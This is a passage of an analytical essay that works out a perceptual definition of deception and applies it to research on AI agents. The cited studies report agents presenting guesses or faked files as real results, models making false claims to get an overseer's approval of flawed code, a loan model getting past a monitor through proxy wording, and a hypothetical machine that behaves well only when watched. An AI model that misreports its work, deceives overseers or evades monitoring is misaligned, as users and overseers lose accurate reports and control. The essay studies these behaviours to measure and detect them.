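Both methods produced agents that didn't deceive. In the defender game, both also found the best honest policy. In the number game, only shielding did. The sender in that game could gain only by influencing the receiver, honestly or otherwise, so removing the link left it with nothing to learn.

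The shield uses the definition to identify deception, so the experiment can't test whether the definition is right. It does show that a program can apply the definition, at least in single-move games. Sahbane and colleagues also held the receiver's policy fixed, and they warn that checking every situation might become impossible in larger problems.

### Lying announcements and models of other minds

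Logicians have approached deception through lying. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011) distinguishes truthful announcements from lies and bluffs. A speaker bluffs when she announces something that she neither believes nor disbelieves. The logic must represent who is speaking, because in a simpler logic, where an unnamed outsider makes every announcement, a liar can end up believing her own lie.

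The computer scientist Chiaki Sakama extended this approach to deception. Fowler, Thieme and Licato, in *Robotic Misdirection, For Good Causes*, discuss his axiom for a credulous listener. With the speaker and listener written in brackets, it is:

[¡(a, φ)] B(b, ψ) ≡ (B(a, ¬φ) ⊃ B(b, [!(a, φ)] ψ))

Here ¡(a, φ) means that a lies that φ, !(a, φ) that a truthfully announces φ, and B(b, ψ) that b believes ψ. Square brackets mean "after". In words, b believes ψ after a's lie if, given that a believes φ is false, b believes that ψ holds after a truthful announcement of φ. The listener responds to the lie as though it were true. If the clerk's employer would conclude from a truthful "I posted it" that the letter will arrive tomorrow, he concludes the same from the lie.

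Fowler and colleagues are more interested in listeners who accept only what fits their existing beliefs. They use the cognitive event calculus, a logic with separate operators for what an agent perceives, knows, believes, says and intends at a given time. Their main rule for such listeners is:

S(a, t, φ) ∧ φ is consistent with b's beliefs at t → B(b, t, φ)

If a says φ at time t, and φ is consistent with what b believes, then b comes to believe φ.

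In their example, a robot guards a laboratory and has the key. A thief asks to be let in. The robot wants him to leave without a confrontation, so it says it gave the key to the building's secretary. This fits what the thief knows about secretaries, so he believes it, concludes that the robot doesn't have the key, and stops asking.

Their rule for success has two conditions: the robot was trying to deceive the thief, and the thief did what the robot wanted. Neither condition involves the thief's beliefs. If he disbelieved the robot but left because he heard footsteps, this would still count as a successful deception under the rule. Their rules for deception also don't use the calculus's operator for perceiving, which could separate what the thief hears from what he concludes.

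Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, add the deceiver's model of the victim. A deceiver called Donald answers a question from Ivan, and Donald's starting point is:

D(Donald, B(Ivan, φ)) ∧ B(Donald, ¬φ) ∧ B(Donald, B(Ivan, ψ → φ))

Donald wants Ivan to believe φ, believes that φ is false, and believes that Ivan would infer φ from ψ. He simulates how Ivan would react to each possible answer and finds that saying ψ would work. He then estimates his chance of success by multiplying Ivan's trust in him (0.4), his own communicative skill (0.8) and his confidence in his model of Ivan (0.8), which gives about 0.26.

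A cautious Donald attempts deception only if the estimate is at least 0.75, so he truthfully tells Ivan that ψ is false. Ivan is a sceptic who trusts Donald too little to accept this answer, so he believes that ψ is true. From this he infers φ, which is what Donald wanted him to believe.

Sarkadi and colleagues call this "unintended deception", which fits poorly with their definition of deception as an intention. Under the perceptual definition, Ivan is wrong because of Donald's answer, but Donald didn't give the answer for that effect, so the explanation clause excludes this case. The result also depends on Ivan believing the opposite of whatever he distrusts, whereas a more sensible sceptic would decide that he couldn't tell whether the answer was true.

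### Inferring a journey from a suitcase

The man who packs his suitcase in full view to catch a thief, as in Kant's example, is a deceiver on nearly any definition that uses false belief and intention. The thief breaks in, as he would if he knew the house was empty, and he would have stayed away if he had known it wasn't. The man packed so that the thief would break in, and the man himself doesn't believe he is going anywhere.

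The perceptual definition also implies that the thief was deceived, but less directly, because it needs a category such as "someone about to leave". If categories had to be identifiable by sight alone, he would have recognised everything correctly, and the definition would imply, clearly wrongly, that nobody deceived him.

The thief has a category for households that are about to leave, because he responds to them differently from households that are staying at home. He reports that the man is about to leave, which is false, and he wouldn't have reported it if the man hadn't packed. The man packed to cause this report, so the example counts as false recognition. But "recognition" must then include conclusions that the victim draws from what he sees.

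The pilot also draws a conclusion. He sees an outline from the air and reports a vehicle with an engine and a gun, though he has checked for neither. The thief's conclusion takes more steps and relies on knowing why people pack, but it is hard to say at which step recognition ends and inference begins.

### Seeing what one doesn't believe

A person can perceive something falsely without believing it, as in a visual illusion. Two lines of equal length look unequal when one ends in arrowheads and the other in reversed arrowheads, even to a woman who has just measured them. She has no false belief, so on the traditional definition she has not been deceived, although part of her visual system still represents one line as longer.

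Whether she is deceived under the perceptual definition depends on which process we treat as the recogniser. If she has to cut a ribbon to match one of the lines, she will rely on the ruler, so the process that determines her action correctly classifies the lines as equal. Similarly, a pilot who learns from a spy that the tank is rubber reports a decoy, even though it may still look as much like a tank as ever.

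This answer works less well when different processes control different actions. Suppose a town puts a cardboard police officer beside a road. A man who drives past every day knows it is cardboard, but he still brakes before he has thought about it. On the behavioural test, he doesn't believe there is an officer, because knowing that there isn't one makes no difference to his braking. That seems right, but the definition then treats him like someone who brakes there because of a bend.

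The perceptual definition allows a more detailed description of him. The process that controls his braking falsely recognises an officer, but the process that controls what he tells his passengers doesn't. The figure therefore has the effect the town wanted, even though he knows it isn't an officer. Most people would say that the figure no longer deceives him, so we should go by his considered report when applying the definition to the whole person. This choice between processes may not arise for a frog or a spam filter.

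Illusions also arise without a deceiver. Fowler and colleagues mention the photograph of a striped dress that some people saw as white and gold and others as black and blue. Some viewers must have been wrong, but nobody took the photograph to mislead them. The photograph fails the explanation clause even for viewers who believed what they saw.

### The spoken lie

When the clerk says that she posted the letter, her employer hears her correctly. If the only category for what he perceives is "she said that she posted it", his report is true.

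One possible category is "the letter is in the post". Her words would then be evidence for a posted letter, just as an outline is evidence for a tank. But this brings back the baseline problem, because he might have assumed the letter had gone even if she had said nothing.

The category "sincere report that the letter is in the post" avoids this difficulty. He mistakes her statement for a sincere report. If she had said nothing, he would have had no report to misjudge, whatever he assumed about the letter. So the lie is deception by false recognition of a sincere report, and usually also of a posted letter.

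The two categories lead to different conclusions when a lie turns out to be true. Suppose a colleague noticed the letter on the clerk's desk and posted it without telling her. Her employer is then right about the letter but wrong to think she was being honest. It seems fair to say that she has deceived him, but only about her honesty.

They also differ when she is mistaken. If she put the letter in a disused postbox, he is wrong about the letter but right that her report is sincere. The sincerity category excludes this honest mistake even without the explanation clause.

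Sakama's axiom has a similar structure, since the listener responds to a lie as he would to a truthful announcement.

Sincerity doesn't cover every deception in speech, however. The traveller who distrusts you takes your truthful warning about a dangerous road for an insincere one. The better category here is "safe road", which he falsely recognises because of what you said. His mistake about your sincerity looks like blocked recognition, but the baseline is meant to hold the truth fixed, and if you had stayed silent there would have been no sincere report to recognise.

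### Do such categories make the definition trivial?

Once we count "someone about to leave" and "sincere report" as categories, it may seem that anything could be one. For any false belief, we could invent a category of situations in which the belief is true and treat the victim's whole mind as the recogniser. "False recognition" would then mean the same thing as "false belief".

The definition of a category rules out some cases, because the victim must be able to tell members of the category from other things and must respond to them differently. An employer who asks for a receipt when the story is odd or the clerk has lied before has a category of sincere reports. We could find out which cues he uses, and a liar can fake those cues much as an army copies the outline of a tank.

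The credulous listener in Sakama's framework has no category of sincere reports, because he treats every announcement as truthful, so a lie can't make him falsely recognise one. A lie can still make him falsely recognise a posted letter if he can sometimes tell in other ways, such as by looking in the tray, whether a letter has gone. The same sentence therefore deceives the two employers about different things, which wouldn't follow if we could choose categories freely.

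When applied to people, the perceptual definition comes very close to a definition by belief, particularly when belief means acceptance, because both infer what is in the victim's mind from what the victim does. The two still differ because an evolved function can satisfy the explanation clause where there is no intention, and because of cases like the cardboard officer. Anyone using the perceptual definition must also say which input led to which report, whereas one can accuse somebody of causing a false belief without saying how.

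### Manipulation without deception

In *Manipulation and Deception*, the philosopher Shlomo Cohen (2018) argues that whether causing a false belief counts as deception depends on how the belief is caused. He holds that deceiving someone means convincing them of a falsehood, and that people can intentionally cause false beliefs without doing this.

In one of his examples, a company makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm. Customers come to think the pills are stronger than a rival's, which are orange but otherwise identical. In another, you make your house smell of fresh pine before buyers visit, and they overestimate its market price. In a third, two shops charge 3% more for paying by card. One announces a surcharge for cards and the other a discount for cash, and customers wrongly conclude that the second is cheaper.

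Cohen calls all of these manipulation. Neither a colour nor a smell states anything that could be false, and the sign about the discount is true. But people commonly understand packing a suitcase to mean "I am about to go on a journey", so Cohen counts it as communicating a falsehood without words.

| Case | Cohen's verdict | Perceptual definition |
|---|---|---|
| Packing a suitcase in plain view | Deception | False recognition of a departure |
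| Blue tranquillisers | Manipulation | False recognition of a stronger drug |
| The smell of pine | Manipulation | False recognition of a more valuable house |
| A "cash discount" | Manipulation | False recognition of a cheaper shop |
| Stimulating someone's brain | Manipulation | No deception, if the act must work through the senses |

The last row shows why the perceptual definition needs a restriction. To cover a false recognition manual, the definition had to let the recogniser depend on the deceiver's act. Unrestricted, it would also count a surgeon who implanted a belief with an electrode as a deceiver, which Cohen points out isn't what "deception" normally means. Requiring the act to work through the sensory channel keeps the manual, which the pilot reads, and excludes the electrode, which bypasses his eyes.

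The definitions disagree in the middle rows. The company chose blue so that customers would misjudge the pill, and they would have judged an orange one correctly. As Cohen says, every pill must have some colour, so no neutral pill can serve as the baseline. But the company compared the colours when it chose one, so orange is a reasonable alternative.

According to Cohen, a deceiver feeds false data to a judgement that otherwise works normally, while a manipulator makes the judgement work badly. In perceptual terms, a deceiver gives misleading input to a sound recogniser, and a manipulator exploits an unsound one. The pilot's rule is sound because most things that look like tanks are tanks. A rule that treats blue pills as strong is unsound because a pill's colour is no evidence of its strength. The distinction is useful, but it is one of degree. A fish's rule of biting at anything small and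 wriggling works well in some waters and would work badly where anglerfish were common.

Cohen also requires the falsehood to cause the belief directly. Suppose A tells B something so implausible that B doesn't believe it. B then thinks that A would be taking a great risk by saying it if it were untrue, and he doesn't think A is that bold. So he believes it after all, as A had planned. Cohen calls this manipulation rather than deception, because B went wrong by misjudging A's boldness. But B has taken an insincere report for a sincere one, and deciding how far to trust a speaker is a normal part of listening. The clerk's employer presumably made the same kind of judgment more quickly.

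The distinction matters to Cohen partly for moral reasons. He thinks deception is wrong unless something justifies it, whereas much manipulation, such as smiling to ease a conversation or waiting for a good moment to ask a favour, needs no justification. The perceptual definition does not imply that deception is wrong, so the blue pill can count as deception without any implication that the company did wrong. Still, few people would call the pill's colour deceptive, which suggests that the definition is broader than the ordinary word.

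Cohen also holds that communicating a falsehood isn't always enough for deception. A secretary to the British War Cabinet rewrote ministers' incoherent discussions into clear minutes. One general often said "China" when he meant Russia. Minutes that say "Russia" give a false impression of the general's words, though they convey his meaning correctly. The secretary made the change so that readers would understand the discussion. Cohen doesn't count this as deception, and the explanation clause also excludes it.

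### Hiding evidence

Cohen says in passing that a seller who conceals a defect in a house deceives the buyer. That seems right, but it fits his own condition badly, because concealing something need not communicate anything. If the seller paints over a damp patch, perhaps the fresh paint conveys "this wall is sound". It is harder to find a message when a suspect burns a letter that would have revealed his motive. The detective who later searches the house sees only an empty drawer, which has no conventional meaning.

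Cohen's account of how deception works gives the opposite answer. The suspect has changed the detective's evidence but not his reasoning. The detective may reason well from what he finds and still conclude that the suspect had no motive. Dropping the requirement of a communicated falsehood could repair the account, while keeping the distinction between spoiling the input to the victim's reasoning and exploiting the victim's bad judgement. The burnt letter would then be deception, and the blue pill would still be manipulation.

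The perceptual definition classifies burning the letter as blocked recognition, because the suspect had a motive and the detective reports that the suspect had none, but would have reported one if the letter had still been in the drawer. The suspect has also deceived the detective under the 2023 definition of Ward and colleagues, provided that the detective acts on his conclusion, for example by dropping the suspect from the inquiry. If the detective notes only that he found nothing and keeps looking for a motive, the suspect has kept him ignorant but has not deceived him under that definition.

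## Measuring deception between artificial agents

To find out whether burning the letter deceived the detective, an experimenter could ask him what he concluded from the empty drawer. In recent experiments on language models, researchers rarely question the victim. Instead, they record that an agent said something false, that another agent made a bad decision, or that the first agent seems to have intended to mislead. Under the perceptual definition, a false statement is deception only if someone believes it.

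### Reports that don't match the record

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave language models tasks they couldn't complete. The models could search the web and use tools to open files, but the experimenters had broken or removed some of the tools. In one kind of task, a user asks a question about an attached file that the agent can't open. The agent is deceptive if, instead of saying that it can't open the file, it guesses and presents the guess as though it came from the file.

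Their definition compares the agent's final report with the record of what it did:

Φ(report, goal) > Φ(record, goal)

Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The user sees only the agent's report, so deception occurs when the report indicates success but the record shows failure.

The table gives averages for 11 models on 200 tasks.

| Obstacle | Agent hid the problem | Agent faked the file |
|---|---|---|
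| The file won't open | 63% | Not measured |
| The file doesn't contain the answer | 76% | Not measured |
| The file won't open, but a similar one nearby will | 54% (used the other file without saying so) | Not measured |
| There is no tool for downloading the file | 72% | 22% |
| The file doesn't exist | 61% | 45% |

An agent that made up a file but labelled it as made up counted as honest. GPT-5 often did this, and it never hid the problem when the file didn't exist. But it hid the problem 62.5% of the time when a file wouldn't open. (All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.)

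These figures measure false output. No user took part, and a judge model read the task, the document and the agent's final response. The victim in the formula is an imaginary reader who believes everything in the report, but a real user might open the fake medical record and notice something odd.

The reason for the false reports is less clear. Some logs show that the agent's search returned "Dose found: None" just before it gave a specific dose, which is hard to explain as an ordinary mistake. But Guo and colleagues suggest that training favours answers that look complete and that agents treat tool errors as minor glitches, which could produce these reports without any aim to deceive. In a further test that fits this explanation, they stopped requiring answers in a fixed format, such as a choice between A, B, C and D, which leaves no room to report that a file wouldn't open. Three models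 then hid problems less often, and in one of them the rate fell from 87.5% to 47.5%.

### False claims to an overseer

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which one language model asks another, the overseer, to approve something that the overseer's guidelines give it grounds to reject, such as computer code with a security flaw. Each model sends up to four messages. The experimenters instruct the first model to use deception in some runs and persuasion or threats in others. In the baseline runs, they don't instruct it to use any of these.

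A claim counts as false if the documents in the scenario contradict it. False claims about the world appeared in 77% of the runs with instructions to deceive, and false claims about the agent's own abilities and access appeared in 10%.

In these runs, the overseer approved the request 43% of the time when the agent had made a false claim and 27% of the time when it hadn't. Smith, Guo and colleagues point out that this comparison isn't causal, because the false claims weren't assigned at random. The models and scenarios that produced more false claims may also have produced more approvals for other reasons. The gap also varied greatly between scenarios. The approval rates were 48% and 16% for requests about data protection, but 48% and 44% for code.

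The gap for code is small partly because agents often won approval with claims they had no way of knowing were true, such as which traffic a piece of network equipment lets through. The documents neither confirmed nor contradicted these claims, so the claims didn't count as false. The overseer then repeated them as fact. This is rare evidence of what the victim recognised, but we can't say whether the error clause holds without knowing whether the claims were true.

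The comparison with the baseline does have a causal interpretation. Instructing an agent to deceive raised approval by 31 percentage points, but this effect of the instruction includes an advantage unrelated to deception. Baseline runs ended at the overseer's first decision, while the other runs continued after a rejection, which gave the overseer more chances to approve.

Instructions to persuade gave the same extra chances and raised approval by 19 points, which leaves a difference of 12 points. That difference doesn't isolate the effect of false claims, because 57% of the runs with instructions to persuade contained a false claim, although the instructions forbade making things up.

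Approval is also a decision, and an overseer who sees through a claim might still approve the code. To measure the error clause, the experimenters would have to ask the overseer whether the code contains the flaw.

The other agent was asked whether it had said anything it believed to be false. Among runs with false claims, the admission rate ranged from 18% to 100% across models. An agent that answers no may have believed its claim, or it may be lying again.

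### Imposters in Minecraft

*Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing perceptual deception, because its agents can mislead by moving as well as by speaking. The agents are vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text. They play a version of the party game Among Us inside Minecraft. Two of the eight players are secretly imposters, who try to kill the other six, the crewmates, without anyone seeing. The crewmates do small jobs called missions, and nobody can speak during this phase. When a player reports a body or presses an alarm, everyone meets to talk and vote on whom to eject.

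The crewmates win if they finish their missions or vote out both imposters. The imposters win if they are at least as numerous as the surviving crewmates, or if time runs out.

Two of the researchers studied records of 48 games and identified 23 kinds of deceptive act, 11 of them without words. They grouped these into six clusters and also labelled each act with one of Whaley's tactics.

| Cluster | Example | Whaley's tactic |
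|---|---|---|
| Camouflage | Pretending to do a mission | Repackaging |
| Pursuit and killing | Killing only when there are no witnesses | Masking |
| Reports and alarms | Reporting the body of one's own victim | Decoying |
| Falsification | Making up an alibi | Inventing |
| Equivocation | Conceding a point as a defence | Repackaging |
| Concealment | Speaking vaguely | Dazzling |

A language model then labelled the other games. Its labels had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the human ones, compared with 0.80 between the two humans. The model's evidence included a private note that the imposter writes with each action to explain its purpose. Movement alone often doesn't reveal the reason for an action, since standing at a workbench looks much the same whether or not the player is pretending. The note gives some evidence of that reason, but it may not describe what actually produced the action.

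In the main comparison, 12 models played 1,152 matches in every possible pairing. Their win rates as imposters ranged from 36.5% to 70.8%. The three best imposters pretended to do missions 12.6 times per game, and the three worst did so 1.9 times. But Kimi K2.5, which came second, relied on falsification more than anything else. Ahn and colleagues conclude that acts without words contribute more to winning than speech does.

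I doubt that the results show this. The comparison of pretended missions is based on six models. In a separate set of 192 matches, games with more pretended missions were no more likely to end in an imposter win (correlation −0.07). Killing without witnesses was the act most correlated with winning (+0.43), but imposters win by killing crewmates, so this correlation would probably exist even if they fooled nobody.

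Winning also depended very little on whether the crewmates could identify the imposters. The crewmates won 105 of the 192 matches, but only 7 of those by voting. In one part of the experiment, giving the crewmates a different kind of memory and planning cut the imposters' win rate from 60% to 25%, yet all the crewmates' wins came from finishing missions. Presumably they had become better at missions rather than at spotting imposters.

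The experiment provides a good deal of evidence about what imposters do, but little about what crewmates recognise. A count of pretended missions doesn't show whether any crewmate believed the imposter was an honest worker. Ahn and colleagues warn that some of the acts they label as deception may simply be good play.

The role of vision is also uncertain. Imposters with only a first-person view killed nobody in ten games, so in the main experiments every agent also received a text description of the map with the players' last known positions. Play broke down without the images too, so they still mattered, but a crewmate could learn from the text where an imposter was without seeing it.

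### Definitions by effect and by inner state

Researchers disagree about whether an experiment has to look inside the deceiver at all. The survey by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), *AI Deception*, proposes a definition based on effect and benefit. A system sends a signal, and a receiver forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if these conditions hold:

- the receiver's action benefits the system, or could do so;
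- the action is reasonable given what the receiver believes;
- that belief doesn't match what the system itself believes.

The survey presents this as a way to avoid attributing intentions to machines, but the last condition attributes beliefs to them, which is nearly as controversial. That condition also allows the receiver's belief to be true. The clerk whose letter a colleague secretly posted would therefore deceive her employer about the letter as well as about her honesty, if she benefits.

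Chen and colleagues also want to separate deception from hallucination, in which a model produces false or unfounded content without using it strategically. Inventing academic references, for example, is an error if the model lacks real ones. To count it as deception, they look for signs that the model invents references more often when it benefits from doing so, that it keeps doing so in similar situations, and that the references change what readers believe and do. With these checks, they try to fill in the explanation clause using behaviour alone.

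In the draft *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Thormann argues that definitions based on behaviour don't reliably separate deception from error. He considers a definition from the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who calls a statement deceptive if it tends to move the listener away from what she would believe with all the relevant information and time to think. He also considers one from Leonard Dung, who says a system can deceive if it causes false beliefs because they help it reach its goals.

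Mary's phone shows the wrong date, so she thinks that Monday is Tuesday. John makes fun of her, and she shows him the phone, which convinces him. She has moved him away from the truth, and his false belief spares her further mockery, so she satisfies both definitions. But she has only made a mistake. A language model could do the same. If forum posts in its training data had taught it that a seahorse emoji exists, it might sincerely say so and link to one of the posts to satisfy a doubtful user. (Neither philosopher was defining strategic deception, which Thormann acknowledges.)

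Thormann's solution is to require inner states that resemble beliefs and desires but demand much less. Their function is to work together, so that the system tends to bring about what it "desires" if what it "believes" is true. They must also be able to vary separately. A thermostat just qualifies, because its reading and its target temperature can change independently and together determine whether the heating comes on. An animal's alarm call that always produces the same response does not. On this basis, a system strategically deceives another agent if:

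- its behaviour causes the other agent to believe something false, or keeps it from believing the truth;
- the system "believes" that the thing is false;
- the system behaves this way because it "desires" the other agent to have the false belief and "believes" that the behaviour will produce it.

The first condition is very close to false recognition and blocked recognition. The other conditions exclude the stick insect and an opossum that plays dead by reflex.

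Mary's case shows that one piece of behaviour can't always separate deception from error, but behaviour across many situations might. You could give Mary a phone with the right date and see whether she still insists that it's Tuesday, or give the model a reliable list of emojis. Thormann accepts that behaviour will sometimes be the best evidence for inner states. The explanation clause in the perceptual definition excludes Mary because she wanted John to know what day it was, and the fact that he would be wrong wasn't among her reasons for telling him.

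A better argument for looking inside an agent is that a skilled deceiver might behave exactly like an honest agent in every test. Researchers have trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true or what a character in a story believes. Thormann suggests using probes to look for activity that represents the listener acquiring a false belief. If disrupting that activity made the model worse at deceiving, this would be evidence that the activity helps cause the deception. He doesn't think existing experiments establish this causal link.

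### Why labelled examples are hard to get

Anyone who builds a deception detector, with probes or otherwise, has to test it on examples already known to be deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) say in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that there are too few such examples. They want to detect strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

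Misleading behaviour may be just a habit. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may want its owner to think it needs the toilet, or it may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. Seeing whether the dog stops whining when its owner is clearly sceptical could help you tell which.

Other researchers trained a model to assess loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which got past the monitor. Here too, it is unclear whether the model planned this or learned to do it without planning.

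A model may also be role-playing. In one widely used test, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent, and the "President" asks whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure and included stage directions about its posture and steady voice. When Smith, Chughtai and Nanda asked the model who would write such a prompt, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

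Under the perceptual definition, nobody in this scene is deceived, whatever the model intended, because the President is fictional and the user who supplied the scenario knows about the breach. Role-play matters less in the Minecraft game, where the crewmates are separate agents and can be wrong about who the imposters are even if the imposters are only following instructions. But the definition doesn't help someone who wants to detect intent, because an attempt that deceives nobody may still be a warning sign.

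A prompt can change what a model appears to believe. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. Labelling its answers as lies assumes that it still "knew" it was Gemini.

The model's written reasoning can settle some cases, since the model sometimes writes down a plan to deceive. But labels based on that reasoning would mark deception as honest whenever the model didn't write it out. A detector tested only on such labels might have learned to detect only talk about deception.

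### Deception and confusion

A system that fails to do what people want may be deceiving them, or it may have misunderstood. Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, imagines two gardening machines, Alpha and Beta, whose owners both want native plants in a natural arrangement. Alpha has learned the wrong idea of beauty, so it plants imported tulips in hexagons and proudly explains why. Beta understands what its owner wants but prefers plain grass, which takes less work, so it plants native flowers when the owner is watching and goes back to grass afterwards.

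Young describes the difference using mutual information, written I(X; Y), which measures in bits how much learning one thing tells you about another. Let G be the owner's goal, A the machine's goal and B its behaviour, and let H(G) be the uncertainty about the owner's goal. Confusion means that the machine's goal reveals little about the owner's:

I(G; A) ≪ H(G)

Deception means that behaviour reveals much less about the machine's goal when someone is watching:

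I(A; B | watched) ≪ I(A; B | unwatched)

Suppose that half of a large group of machines aim to grow grass and half aim to grow flowers. When no one is watching, each plants what it aims to grow, so its garden shows its goal, and the mutual information between goal and garden is 1 bit. If they all plant flowers when someone is watching, the observer can't tell their goals from their gardens, and the mutual information is 0.

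The formulas need such a group, or at least some uncertainty about the goals. For one machine whose goal is fixed and known, both sides of the second formula are 0. Mutual information also measures only whether two things vary together, so it can be high even when they disagree. If half the owners wanted flowers and half wanted grass, and every machine adopted the goal its owner didn't want, I(G; A) would reach its maximum of 1 bit even though every machine had the wrong goal.

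Young argues that confusion and deception can look the same to a person who sees only what a system does when watched. A model that agrees with everything a user says may have learned that agreement is the goal, or it may know better and flatter people while they are evaluating it. Unannounced checks could help distinguish the two. But behaving differently under observation isn't always deceptive. A robot mower, for example, stops when someone walks onto the lawn.

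The perceptual definition distinguishes the two gardens by what their owners perceive. Alpha's owner correctly sees tulips, while Beta's owner reports a garden of native plants when it is grass for most of the year. However, confusion can also leave the victim wrong, as in the seahorse emoji example, and then only the explanation clause distinguishes it from deception.

### Testing what the victim recognises

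A direct test of the perceptual definition would measure what the victim recognizes with and without the deceiver's act, while keeping the facts the same. This should be easier with artificial agents than with birds, because an experimenter can copy an artificial agent and test it in both conditions.

Suppose an imposter in the Minecraft game is about to pretend to do a mission while a crewmate watches. The experimenter saves the game at that moment and continues it twice, once with the imposter pretending and once with it standing still in the same place. After each version, the experimenter asks a copy of the crewmate whether the player is doing a mission, with "cannot tell" as a possible answer. The copy takes no further part in the game, so the question can't make the original crewmate suspicious.

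Since these models don't always give the same answer, the experimenter would have to repeat this many times. If the crewmate reported a mission in 70 of 100 runs with the pretence and 25 of 100 without it, at least 45 of the 70 false reports, or 64%, would depend on the pretence. As with the katydids, the result might change with the baseline, so an imposter that walks past without stopping would be worth trying too. For blocked recognition, the experimenter could compare a killing behind a wall with the same killing in full view, and ask the copy whether that player has killed anyone.

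The same method would work for the overseer. The experimenter could stop a conversation just before a false claim, decide at random whether the agent makes the claim or leaves it out, and then ask a copy of the overseer whether the code has a flaw. Unlike the comparison of 43% with 27%, this would show the effect of the claim itself.

Testing the explanation clause requires a further experiment that varies whether anyone is there to mislead. If imposters pretend to do missions just as often in an empty room, the presence of a crewmate doesn't prompt the pretence. They might still be deceivers if training had rewarded the habit because it fooled crewmates, just as a stick insect still looks like a twig when no birds are around.
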